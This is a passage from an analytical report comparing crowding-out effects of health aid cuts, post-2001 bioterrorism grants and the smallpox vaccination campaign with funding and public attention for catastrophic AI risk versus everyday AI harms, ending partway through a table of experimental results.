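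PEPFAR's gentler withdrawal from some Ugandan districts in the mid-2010s had milder effects. The share of newly diagnosed people who started treatment still rose in those districts, but significantly more slowly than in districts that kept their funding (Sutherland, Agala and colleagues, 2018, *Changes in HIV and Non-HIV service delivery outcomes at the subnational level*).

### What lasted

Laboratory equipment left behind when a donor leaves can quickly become useless, because a laboratory also needs test kits, technicians and someone to bring in the samples. *Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (Brazier, Duda and colleagues, 2026) covers a survey of 76 HIV clinics and programs in 32 countries, conducted in June and July 2025. About a third reported disruptions to laboratory services since January, and fewer than a third of those had fully resolved them. Where equipment,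 supplies and staff all remained in place, the work continued. At the facilities that sent PEPFAR data in every quarter, the number of tests measuring the virus in patients' blood was almost exactly the same in 2025 as in 2024.

Simpler equipment may last better. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, HIV testing of newborns dipped during the stoppage and then rose above its previous level. Saito and colleagues attribute this partly to small machines in the clinic, so nobody has to transport samples. The numbers were small, though, at fewer than eight tests a week across 75 facilities.

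Records were more fragile. In the South African clinics, partner staff had entered much of the data, and there was still a backlog in December 2025. PEPFAR's official release for 2025 included only the last quarter, on the grounds that the earlier data were less complete. Honermann and colleagues could study the full year only because the government had accidentally published all four quarters a few months earlier. A disease program's information system may be very useful to others, but only while someone pays people to enter the data.

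Jobs that depended entirely on the donor fared worst, particularly those of community workers. The people who held these jobs still have their skills, and some governments may eventually hire them. So far, the assets that have lasted best are those that someone else was already paying for or that still had American funding.

### Did other patients lose or gain?

Almost all of this evidence is about HIV care. There is little sign so far that staff have returned to public clinics after the tens of thousands of layoffs. Most of the workers who lost their jobs weren't nurses, and a health ministry can hire the nurses only if it can pay their salaries. South African clinics filled gaps with interns and temporary workers. Government nurses there took over the departed staff's patients and some of their outreach. This presumably left the nurses less time for other patients, but the researchers didn't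 measure that.

The most direct account of damage to other care comes from Nakivale, a settlement of more than 274,000 refugees in Uganda. For *Global Aid Cuts and Local Health Consequences in Nakivale Refugee Settlement, Uganda*, Lee, Bjelland and colleagues (2026) interviewed 26 doctors, nurses and other practitioners there in July 2025. All 26 talked about staff cuts, and one estimated that almost half the staff at their facility had been laid off. Some HIV and tuberculosis departments closed, and the outpatient and maternity departments had to take over part of their work. Some facilities stopped admitting patients overnight, and ambulances ran short of fuel toward the end of the month.

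But much of this harm came from cuts to other aid, not to HIV funding. The World Food Programme had been giving a porridge mix to pregnant women who came for checkups and to children who came for vaccinations. When it largely stopped, practitioners said, many women put off their first checkup until the seventh or eighth month, and fewer parents brought their children to be vaccinated. Refugees were losing cash and food rations at the same time. The interviews are good evidence that cutting many kinds of aid at once hurts general care, but they can't show how much of the damage came from the HIV cuts.

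There is limited evidence from Brazier and colleagues' survey, in which 11% of sites reported shortages of tuberculosis drugs and 8% reported shortages of common antibiotics, which are needed for many kinds of infection. The sites were HIV clinics, many of them in city hospitals, and nobody has yet published a comparable survey of ordinary village clinics.

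## What did bioterrorism funding do to local health departments?

Bioterrorism is closer to catastrophic AI risk than HIV is, because governments have to prepare for a disaster that has mostly not happened. HIV was already killing thousands of people every day when PEPFAR began. In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to American news offices and senators, and five people died. Congress responded with large grants to state and local health departments. Like some national AI testing bodies today, these departments also had ordinary harms to deal with. Their staff vaccinated children, traced tuberculosis and inspected restaurants.

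### What the grants paid for

Federal spending on state and local preparedness rose from $67 million in fiscal year 2001 to $940 million in 2002, according to *Ready or Not?* (Trust for America's Health, 2003). A separate program provided about $125 million for hospitals.

Health departments badly needed the money. *Emergency Preparedness, Bioterrorism, and the States* (Markowitz and Rosner, 2004) reports that when the CDC tested e-mail to local health departments before the attacks, only 35% of the messages arrived. Doctors in Illinois still reported outbreaks by telephone or by mailing a form.

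Each state got a fifth of its money immediately and the rest after federal officials reviewed its plan. Each state had to provide at least one epidemiologist, a specialist who tracks how diseases spread, for every metropolitan area of more than 500,000 people. It also needed a way for hospitals, health officials and police to exchange information at any hour. GAO's *HHS Bioterrorism Preparedness Programs* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, lists 14 critical benchmarks, such as a plan for receiving drugs from the national stockpile. No state had met all the program's requirements when the first grants ended in August 2003.

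Several of the broader goals behind those benchmarks cover other infectious disease outbreaks as well as bioterrorism, so the grants were partly a diagonal program, at least on paper.

The states spent much of the money on things they could use every day. Texas soon went from eight laboratories that could test for anthrax during office hours to ten that could do it around the clock. Colorado hired 14 epidemiologists. Kentucky upgraded two animal laboratories, on the grounds that terrorists might infect milk, eggs or chickens. *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of public health laboratories, reports that many laboratories also hired staff and began molecular typing, which helps investigators tell whether scattered cases of food poisoning have the same source.

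Hiring was slower than buying equipment. Virginia had filled only about a third of its 138 new positions when its preparedness chief spoke to Markowitz and Rosner. "You don't create epidemiologists overnight," said Mary Selecky, Washington State's health secretary. Local departments also had to wait for the states to share the money. By late 2003, only 17 states and the District of Columbia had passed on at least half of it, although some other states had bought technology that both state and local departments could use.

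### The smallpox campaign

On December 13, 2002, President George W. Bush announced that the government would offer health workers the smallpox vaccine, 25 years after the last natural case. Officials feared that terrorists or a hostile government might have the virus, though Bush said there was no sign of an imminent attack. The CDC first aimed to vaccinate 500,000 volunteers in 30 days, who would then investigate any outbreak and vaccinate other people. Next, the vaccine would be offered to up to 10 million more health and emergency workers, and then to any members of the public who insisted.

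The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), the main independent review, describes how far the campaign fell short. The CDC had asked the institute to advise it during the campaign. Vaccination began on January 24, 2003, with four doctors in Connecticut. After ten weeks, 31,297 people had been vaccinated. By the end of July 2004 the total was 39,579, about 8% of the first target.

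The target itself had little basis. The government's vaccine advisers first recommended vaccinating no more than 20,000 people. They later accepted 500,000 after what their chairman called a "back-of-the-envelope" calculation, which assumed about 100 people at each of 5,100 hospitals.

Many hospitals and health workers declined to take part because the vaccine had known risks and nobody would tell them how likely an attack was. In late March three recently vaccinated people died of heart attacks. Later research found no sign that the vaccine had caused the deaths, although it appeared to cause heart inflammation in some people. Vaccinations fell from several thousand a week to a few hundred by the end of April. Congress didn't pass a plan to compensate people injured by the vaccine until that month, when the campaign was already failing.

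The campaign also cost much more than the CDC had expected. The CDC's director put the basic cost of giving the vaccine at $13 per person, according to GAO's *Smallpox Vaccination* (2003). Surveys by the associations of state and local health officials produced average costs of $265 and $204, which included planning, training and follow-up. At those rates, the full 500,000 vaccinations would have cost between $100 million and $135 million.

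The CDC expected departments to pay for this from their bioterrorism grants. But officials said in March 2003 that they had already committed all but 7% of that money, which would leave about $64 million nationwide. The federal government offered another $100 million in May. One local official told Congress that the money came too late for her agency, which had already "cut other commitments".

### Which services suffered?

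There seems to be no national count of the hours health departments spent on smallpox. Dennis Perrotta, the state epidemiologist of Texas, told Markowitz and Rosner that the smallpox campaign and two bioterrorism grants took up 90% of his time. California's health departments took staff from several programs, most of all from routine immunization. Tennessee had to redirect staff from projects to eliminate tuberculosis and control syphilis.

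When the National Association of County and City Health Officials (NACCHO) surveyed local departments in March 2003, 79% of the 539 that answered a question about smallpox work said it was hurting their other preparations for bioterrorism (*Local agencies say smallpox vaccinations hurting other efforts*). About 53% said they had diverted resources from other services, such as childhood immunization, to smallpox and other bioterrorism work. Another NACCHO survey, with 718 respondents, found lower figures of 58% for other bioterrorism work and 35% for other health programs (*NACCHO Official Says Unfunded Smallpox Vaccination Program Hurts Readiness*, Infection Control Today).

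NACCHO was asking the federal government for more money at the time, and the departments under the most strain may have been the most likely to answer the surveys. The surveys also counted a department that postponed one clinic the same as one that closed several. They are good evidence that diversion was common, but little evidence of how much care people missed.

CBS News reported that some services were disrupted: Memphis had put some childhood immunizations and diabetes screenings on hold, and Camden County, New Jersey, had canceled family planning clinics. The Institute of Medicine's final chapter, *Lessons Learned from the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, describes a county that was fighting a tuberculosis outbreak while budget cuts and the smallpox campaign strained its resources.

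The smallpox campaign crowded out general capacity, at least for some months. It also hindered preparation for other kinds of bioterrorism. Virginia's preparedness chief, Lisa Kaplowitz, complained that smallpox was drawing attention away from plague, anthrax and botulism, which she thought terrorists were more likely to use.

### SARS, West Nile virus and monkeypox

Health departments soon used the new staff against natural outbreaks. SARS, a respiratory disease, spread from China in early 2003 and killed nearly 800 people worldwide. American health agencies told the Institute of Medicine that preparing for smallpox had helped them respond to SARS by improving disease surveillance and communication with doctors. In Texas, Perrotta's department also used the state's bioterrorism teams for other public health problems. He thought the teams had made the state better able to handle SARS and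 West Nile virus, which mosquitoes carry.

These accounts are plausible, but they come from people whose departments received the money. The Institute of Medicine found little empirical evidence of how much the response to SARS had improved.

The evidence is more specific for monkeypox, a relative of smallpox that reached the Midwest in May 2003. A shipment of exotic rodents had infected pet prairie dogs, which infected their owners. Health departments reported 71 confirmed or suspected cases in six states. The smallpox vaccine also protects against monkeypox, and because of the campaign, all six states had the vaccine and people trained to give it. Thirty people received the vaccine. Doctors were also more alert to unusual rashes.

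Even so, nobody told the CDC about the first cases for 13 days, because local experts were trying to identify the disease themselves. With smallpox, that delay could have been deadly. It was also a coincidence that the smallpox vaccine could prevent the new disease. The vaccinators' training would have been much less useful in a food-poisoning outbreak.

### Did states cut their own health budgets?

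Thirty-two states cut their own public health spending between the 2002 and 2003 fiscal years, as federal money was arriving, according to Trust for America's Health. This looks like the displacement economists have found when health ministries receive foreign aid. OODA Loop's news summary *Bioterrorism Preparedness Is Criticized* reports that the CDC did not check whether states were using its grants to replace their own spending.

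But a recession had left most states with large deficits, and they were cutting many other services. Massachusetts removed 50,000 people from Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. California's projected deficit reached $38 billion. The states would probably have cut their health departments even without the grants. A better test would be whether they cut public health more than similar agencies that received no new federal money, but the 32-state count doesn't allow that comparison.

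It is hard to tell, even for a single state, whether the grants replaced state money or prevented losses. Ohio's health department lost about 60 of 300 staff, but was sometimes able to rehire laid-off workers into bioterrorism jobs. If the state made the cuts because it knew the federal government would pay, the grants displaced state money. If it would have made them anyway, the grants kept experienced people in public health.

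Either way, those people now had different work. Kentucky moved doctors from maternal and child health to bioterrorism, so the department kept the doctors but had fewer of them caring for mothers and children. In Virginia, by contrast, the governor initially added state money for preparedness because he considered it a state responsibility too, but a $2 billion deficit led to cuts the following year.

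### After the fear faded

The CDC's grants began to shrink almost immediately, from $940 million in 2002 to $870 million in 2003. By 2019 they were about $675 million, roughly half their 2002 value after inflation. States also reduced their preparedness staff. In 2011 North Carolina merged its seven regional teams into four offices and cut field staff to save about $1 million (Donovan, Markiewicz and Horney, 2014, *Changes in public health preparedness services provided to local health departments*).

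Some of the early investment was still useful when a new influenza virus appeared in April 2009. In 2003, Trust for America's Health found that only two states had enough workers to distribute emergency supplies from the national stockpile. A RAND study published a month before the pandemic found that a federal program in 72 metropolitan areas appeared to have made health agencies better at handing out medicines quickly (described in Infection Control Today's *Study Finds Improved Preparedness for Disease Outbreaks and Bioterror*, 2009).

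During the pandemic, states had to distribute antiviral drugs from that stockpile and then organize a large vaccination campaign. Their plans for handing out antibiotics after an anthrax attack were relevant to this work. But Congress also gave health departments more than $1 billion in emergency grants for influenza, so it is hard to say how much of the response depended on the earlier money.

By the time COVID-19 arrived, local health departments had lost roughly a sixth of their 2008 staff, largely because of state and local budget cuts after the financial crisis. In February 2020, the CDC sent out the first coronavirus tests through the laboratory network it had set up for bioterrorism in 1999. Many of the test kits were faulty, so laboratories with suitable machines and trained technicians had to wait weeks for working ones.

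There were also too few people to trace the contacts of everyone infected. Kintziger, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of the COVID-19 response*, warned that the demands of the pandemic might leave departments without the staff for routine work such as investigating food poisoning. Departments had the same problem in 2003, when there was no actual emergency.

### Was the money dual-use?

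Defenders of the grants called them "dual-use", meaning that the same staff and equipment could be used against both terrorism and ordinary disease. For example, an epidemiologist who can trace anthrax can also trace syphilis. Robert Eadie, a health official in Nashville, called bioterrorism "a fancy way to say communicable disease control". Experience with public health emergencies also seems to help cities prepare for bioterrorism, since GAO found that cities with more of it were generally better prepared for an attack.

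Critics objected that infectious disease is only part of public health. Georges Benjamin, who led the association of state health officials, pointed out that bioterrorism had killed five Americans in a year while chronic illnesses and infections killed thousands. In his next budget, the president proposed cutting $57 million from the CDC's work on chronic disease. New Jersey officials had hoped in August 2001 for money to treat 40,000 people for addiction, but after the attacks nobody paid attention to the issue, and better laboratories could not help those patients.

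Even within infectious disease, states that planned for bioterrorism did not always plan for natural outbreaks. By the end of 2003, all 50 states and the District of Columbia had an initial bioterrorism plan, but only 13 had a plan for pandemic influenza, which was far more likely than a bioterrorist attack.

The evidence suggests that the original bioterrorism grants strengthened general public health capacity, but that the smallpox campaign drew resources away from other programs. *Has Bioterrorism Preparedness Improved Public Health?* (Staiti, Katz and Hoadley, 2003) offers the clearest comparison, based on visits to 12 communities from the fall of 2002 into 2003. It reports stronger public health infrastructure and better coordination, with only modest diversion of staff and some delays to other programs. As the visits continued, people became increasingly worried that the smallpox campaign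 was taking resources from immunization and screening.

The grants and the smallpox campaign both responded to the fear of bioterrorism and used the same health departments, but the grants brought new money and paid for staff who could switch to another disease the next day. The smallpox campaign arrived when most of that money was already committed, and it needed nurses for work that would protect people only if smallpox, or a very similar disease, came back.

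## Does funding for catastrophic AI risk replace funding for everyday AI harms?

Private donors pay for much of the AI safety work outside companies and governments. Their grants for catastrophic risk could be new money, as the first bioterrorism grants were, or money that groups working on everyday harms would otherwise have received.

### Who pays for work on catastrophic risk

The fullest public list of these donors is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the online grantmaking platform Manifund last updated on November 1.

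| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45 million |
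| Six smaller funders | about $32 million | about $93 million |
| Simple total | about $570 million | about $1.85 billion |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made up over 70% of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

The totals are rough, and some of the money in them isn't for AI. Coefficient's $409 million includes $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks in general, and its $1 billion for 2026 is for all catastrophic risks. Macroscopic's $100 million is an upper limit that also covers animal welfare. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's guess. The foundation said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it hadn't published a list. That program also covers AI's effects on young people, which would mostly count as everyday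 harms. Longview's $200 million figure comes from a hiring page it has since taken down.

Manifund's table also includes some money twice. Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes its own grants and has a separate row in the table. But Coefficient's public database leaves out some large grants, including $160 million to an organization called Resolution.

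None of this reverses the increase from 2025 to 2026. Even if only half of Coefficient's $1 billion went to AI, the 2026 total would be more than twice the 2025 total.

### Who pays for work on everyday harms

In October 2025 ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford, Mellon, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million initiative. According to MacArthur, it covers democracy, education, culture, work and security.

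That averages $100 million a year, but only part of it will go through a shared fund. Each foundation will give the rest as "aligned" grants from its own budget, and it might have made some of those grants anyway.

The shared fund has started slowly. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) reports that the fund's first grants, in May 2026, totaled $8 million. Nine organizations received $500,000 each, including the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of AI companies, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group. Another $3 million went to a project that will gather people in libraries to discuss how their communities should use AI. The remaining $10 million was for an open call for projects on education, work and culture, which Humanity AI (2026) launched in September.

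The aligned grants are harder to track. Almeida (2026), writing on a software company's blog, reports that MacArthur had made $10 million in such grants by February, including $2 million to AI Now.

Some of Humanity AI's money goes to work that has little to do with preventing harm. One of its $500,000 grants went to Kinfolk Tech, which uses art and technology to change how people remember the past. The grant may be a good use of a foundation's money, but it won't help scam victims.

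This is even more true of the OpenAI Foundation's People-First AI Fund, whose main purpose is to help nonprofits explore and use AI. According to OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* (2026), the fund gave $40.5 million of its first $50 million to 208 community organizations and $9.5 million to groups that use AI, such as one that helps patients get hospital bills forgiven. A second $50 million went to 163 nonprofits in October 2026. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) mentions a jazz workshop that wants to make its concert archive searchable and a legal aid office that is trying out AI for taking on new clients. The grants are unrestricted, so a recipient could spend the money on protecting people from AI, but most of the fund's $100 million shouldn't count as spending on AI harms.

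Philanthropy is also a smaller part of the effort against everyday harms than of the effort against catastrophic risk. Someone unfairly rejected by a hiring tool can complain to a government agency, which pays its own investigators. If they sue and win, the employer pays damages. Companies that run chatbots employ people to block scams and sexual images of children, partly because the law requires it. Foundations' accounts leave out all of this spending, as well as smaller gifts from companies, such as the $2 million for research on children's safety that OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announced in November 2026.

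Companies and governments spend money on catastrophic risk too. Nvidia, for example, has promised computing power worth $250 million over five years for research on the safety and security of AI agents. But laws against discrimination, fraud and invasion of privacy already force companies and governments to spend money to address these harms, whether or not donors do. Comparing $1.85 billion with $100 million a year therefore probably exaggerates the imbalance, though nobody knows by how much.

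### Did any funder move money from one to the other?

Catastrophic AI risk and everyday AI harms mostly have different donors. None of Humanity AI's ten founding members is among the 13 funders in Manifund's table. Ford and MacArthur are old foundations with long records of funding civil rights and public-interest work. Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* traces funding for catastrophic risk to a few private donors interested in the far future of technology, and describes how it then grew with help from technology billionaires and the effective altruism movement. There could be some hidden overlap, since Longview and Astralis handle money for donors they mostly don't name.

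If the old foundations had lost interest in everyday AI harms when people began talking about extinction, their grants should show it. That talk increased sharply in spring 2023, with an open letter calling for a pause in AI development and a statement on extinction risk that the heads of the leading AI companies signed. At the time, the Ford and MacArthur foundations were major funders of three small groups known for work on AI ethics. The Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased systems such as face recognition, AI for the People works on racial justice, and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) does research independently of the big companies.

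| Recipient | Grants from 2019 to 2021 | Grants in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford: $210,000 (2019), $200,000 (2020), $570,000 over five years (2021) | Ford: $1.33 million over three years; MacArthur: $500,000 over two years |
| AI for the People | Ford: $300,000 (2021); MacArthur: $200,000 over two years (2021) | MacArthur: $350,000 over two years |
| DAIR | Ford: $1 million over three years (2021); MacArthur: $1 million over two years (2021) | Ford: $1.1 million over two years |

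Both of Ford's 2023 grants came in August, after the burst of publicity. Its support for DAIR rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000, and its new grant to the Algorithmic Justice League was worth about four times as much per year as the one from 2021. The record has gaps, though, and shows no renewal of MacArthur's $500,000-a-year grant to DAIR. Foundations also plan grants many months ahead, so August 2023 may have been too early to see a change in their priorities.

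The later record is more reassuring. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies pledged more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms, without setting a timetable. Humanity AI's $500 million pledge followed two years later, although the two pledges may include some of the same money. DAIR received one of the $500,000 grants in May 2026, from a fund that both Ford and MacArthur belong to. MacArthur is also raising its overall giving, as the title of its *Increasing Our Charitable Giving Through 2028* (2026) indicates.

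These are three well-known groups, and smaller ones may have done worse. But 2025 was a bad year for charities generally. *Gilded Giving 2026* (Collins, DeVaan and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 69% of American nonprofits reported cuts in their public or private funding that year. A director who blamed an AI ethics group's 2025 layoffs on catastrophic risk funding would need to show that a donor had switched to catastrophic risk, because the group could have lost grants for many other reasons.

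The OpenAI Foundation is the most visible donor funding work on both catastrophic AI risk and everyday AI harms, so it is the most likely place to find money moving from one to the other. Its People-First fund, which makes community grants, stayed at $50 million while its AI resilience program grew from nothing. Few of the community grants were about harm, though, so this is weak evidence about crowding out.

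The sizes of the two fields make large-scale replacement unlikely. By Manifund's figures, catastrophic-risk funding is growing by about $1.3 billion in 2026. If everyday-harm groups lost even 10 cents for each added dollar, they would miss out on $130 million in a single year, more than Humanity AI's average annual budget. That would require a donor who was ready to give them that much and then changed their mind, and there is no sign of one.

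But a rate of displacement too small to detect could still seriously hurt the groups that lost the money. If each dollar for catastrophic risk displaced 1 cent, they would lose $13 million, more than all the first grants from Humanity AI's shared fund. Grant records can rule out wholesale replacement but not a loss of that size.

Money for policy work is also hard to move between causes. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that a policy group's donors affect whom it can influence, so a conservative group benefits from recognizably conservative donors and a European one from European donors. By the same logic, a civil rights group that criticizes AI companies might not want money from a billionaire with a stake in one. If so, much of the money now going to catastrophic risk was never available to that group.

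### Mosquito nets and farm animals

If the money for catastrophic risk wouldn't have gone to AI ethics, it might have gone to causes outside AI. Coefficient supports about a dozen causes, including AI safety and global health, and a loss to global health would be easier to measure. GiveWell (2026), which looks for the most cost-effective health charities, directed $427 million to programs in 2025 and estimates that this will save 86,000 lives, or about one for every $5,000. If a tenth of Coefficient's $1 billion for catastrophic risks would otherwise have gone to programs like these, it would have saved about 20,000 lives at that rate. Extra money would probably save somewhat fewer lives per dollar than this average, because the best opportunities would fill up.

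So far, Coefficient's health giving has grown along with its giving for catastrophic risk. It committed $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, and *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* (Reid, 2026) includes $2 billion for malaria. Coefficient's giving to all causes in 2025 came to a little over $1 billion. Tuna and Moskovitz have therefore paid for the growth in AI grants by spending more in total, not by cutting malaria grants.

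When Coefficient invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, it now donates its shares by default to a malaria charity that pays for mosquito nets, so that it won't have a financial interest in companies its policy grants might affect. Against Malaria Foundation welcomes the arrangement in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though the future value of the shares is unknown.

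However, budgets can rise for a few years because donors have moved later spending forward. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) calls the increase in health giving "a temporary surge", partly meant to bring forward spending that would otherwise have come later. Scharf and colleagues saw a similar shift in timing after fundraising appeals. A couple that plans to give away most of its fortune can raise spending on every cause this year, but money it spends on AI still leaves less for malaria over a lifetime. Global health may therefore lose funding in the 2030s, when nobody will be able to trace the loss to a particular AI grant.

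There is less evidence about animal welfare, which may be more likely to lose funding to AI because it has fewer large donors. Macroscopic set a single limit of $100 million for all its causes, so once it reaches that limit, a bigger AI grant leaves less for animals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, recommended $63 million in its main 2026 round, mostly for reducing extinction risk from AI. It set aside $2 million to $4 million for a separate animal welfare round. But that round and a similar one for climate change were both new in 2026, so Tallinn's interest in AI doesn't seem to have kept the fund from taking up other causes.

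### Growth can matter even if nobody loses a grant

Critics of catastrophic-risk funding have a better argument about influence than about lost grants. Funding creates organizations that train experts, write tests and draft policies, which governments then draw on when they start looking for help with AI. If one field grows ten times as fast as another, it will supply most of the experts and ideas, even if the slower field loses no grants.

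Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient) had given $330 million to the catastrophic-risk field by 2023. Campos and Schiff say it is "difficult to overstate" what this paid for, including new organizations, fellowships, conferences and academic research. Coefficient says its grantees created tests of hacking and biology skills that evaluators use on new models before release. BlueDot, another grantee, had enrolled more than 4,500 people in its courses by late 2025, and some now work at the United Nations and UK AISI. MATS, a research training program that Coefficient also funds, reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security.

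Nobody did anything comparable for everyday harms. Even the shared library of tests that UK AISI helped create includes very few tests for bias. If a donor had spent $100 million on testing hiring and lending software, that might have changed.

The funding gap is likely to widen. In September 2026 Coefficient invited people to found new AI safety organizations, offering as little as $200,000 to start and more than $200 million for those that succeed. It automatically rejects proposals unrelated to catastrophic AI risk. An engineer who wants to start an institute for testing hiring software can apply to Humanity AI instead, but its typical first grant was $500,000. Coefficient's grant to Resolution was 20 times as large as all of Humanity AI's first grants combined.

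Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement is also paying for news coverage of AI. The $10 million equals Humanity AI's entire open call.

Suppose a parliament has time for only one AI law before the next election. Four well-funded institutes have each drafted a detailed bill on testing the most powerful models, while the only group working on automated welfare decisions has three employees and a six-page memo. The parliament will probably pass a bill on powerful models. People wrongly cut off from benefits would then have to wait several years for another chance at a law, even though the small group's budget hasn't fallen.

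This would be crowding out only if the welfare law would have passed without the competition. Often it wouldn't have, because neglected problems usually stay neglected even when nothing displaces them. Influence also doesn't depend only on money. Campos and Schiff note that AI ethics has been unusually successful at winning policymakers' attention, and that government documents on AI strategy nearly always discuss ethics at length. The field achieved this with much smaller grants than work on catastrophic risk receives. But the argument does show that parliamentary timetables and hiring lists are better places to look for damage than foundations' accounts.

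### Money that nobody has promised yet

The separation between donors may not last, because the AI boom is creating fortunes whose owners haven't chosen a cause. In October 2026 Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit. Those shares would be worth $100 billion if the company reached a value of $2 trillion (Olson, 2026, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*). One percent of that would be twice Humanity AI's five-year budget. The OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI was worth about $130 billion.

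Some of this money could go to everyday harms. Anthropic named work on AI's effect on jobs as one possible use for the fund and had already committed $200 million to that problem. Its co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares in the company, and many employees are newly rich.

The two fields could be competing for money from donors like these. Unequal growth would then affect grants as well as laws, because donors can much more easily give $50 million to a field that already has large organizations and people to recommend them. Coefficient was advising more than 20 individual donors on AI safety in 2025, and it offers to compile a list of grants for anyone giving at least $250,000 a year. If a new donor would otherwise have gone to Ford for advice, groups working on everyday harms miss out on that donor's money without knowing it.

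A fall in AI share prices would help test whether funding for catastrophic AI risk replaces funding for everyday harms. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have much of their wealth invested in AI, so a crash could cut catastrophic-risk funding as suddenly as the United States cut health aid in 2025. The lost money would probably not move to work on everyday harms, just as little of that aid moved to general health care. But a crash big enough to test this might also shrink the endowments behind Humanity AI.

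## Does talk of AI catastrophe draw attention away from present harms?

Foundations can give more money when a new cause appears, but legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space, so many critics of catastrophic-risk work worry about attention as well as grants. Their warnings became common in 2023, after the pause letter and the extinction statement.

That June, Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, complained that people were using a "ghost story" to "hijack attention" from the problems regulation needs to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems, thought a "sci-fi narrative" was distracting people from work they could start immediately. In October, Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, warned that calling hypothetical harms more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

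The June 2023 Nature editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* gave two reasons for concern about talk of AI catastrophe. The idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating AI companies. It also lets a small, homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate and leaves out other communities.

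### The argument and its premises

The most explicit version of the distraction argument comes from people who reject it. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed it from editorials, interviews and blog posts:

1. Talk of AI catastrophe has four effects.
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions, where they call for self-regulation.
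   - It lets AI companies turn public debate toward future risks.
   - It leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
2. If talk of catastrophe has these effects, it distracts people from dealing with the harms AI causes today.

If both premises are true, talk of catastrophe distracts people from those harms. Swoboda and colleagues doubt both premises. For each of the four effects, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of catastrophe causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

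Investment in generative AI did grow almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they attribute that growth to ChatGPT. More investment could also pay for work on both present and catastrophic harms.

Technology executives are prominent in AI policy. Tobacco and energy executives were also prominent in their own fields, but they usually played down the dangers of their products. Professors, politicians and philanthropists also signed the extinction statement.

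Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that companies are steering the debate. For example, when Google's Gemini model produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in early 2024, the company's chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. This example is weak because it shows how a company handles a scandal, not what its lobbyists discuss with ministers. They accept that a company could distract people by talking only about abstract future systems and explicitly playing down current harms. But this would be risky, because frightened voters might demand stricter rules for all AI.

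Their evidence about politicians comes mainly from California. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

They argue that even if all four effects were real, people might not pay less attention to everyday harms, because worrying about extinction can lead them to consider many ways AI could go wrong. They concede there could be "some" distraction. For example, removing toxic text from training data might be a priority for someone concerned about bias but seem useless to someone concerned about losing control of AI.

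These objections show that the critics hadn't proved their case, but distraction could still happen in ways the four effects don't cover. For example, a reporter might spend a month on extinction and never get to a story about welfare software. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute.

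### Experiments with headlines

In 2024, two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments to test whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people less concerned about AI's everyday harms (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

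One group read five headlines, with short introductions, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's immediate dangers to society, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, everyday harms and benefits. In February the main question was how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi realized this might mix up likelihood and severity, so in May they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In June they used all three questions.

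The table shows the estimated effect of reading the catastrophe headlines, in points on the rating scale.

| What participants rated | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–5) | **+0.28** | – | **+0.25** |
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe (1–10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause everyday harms (1–5) | **+0.18** | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause everyday harms (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
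| Likelihood of everyday harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
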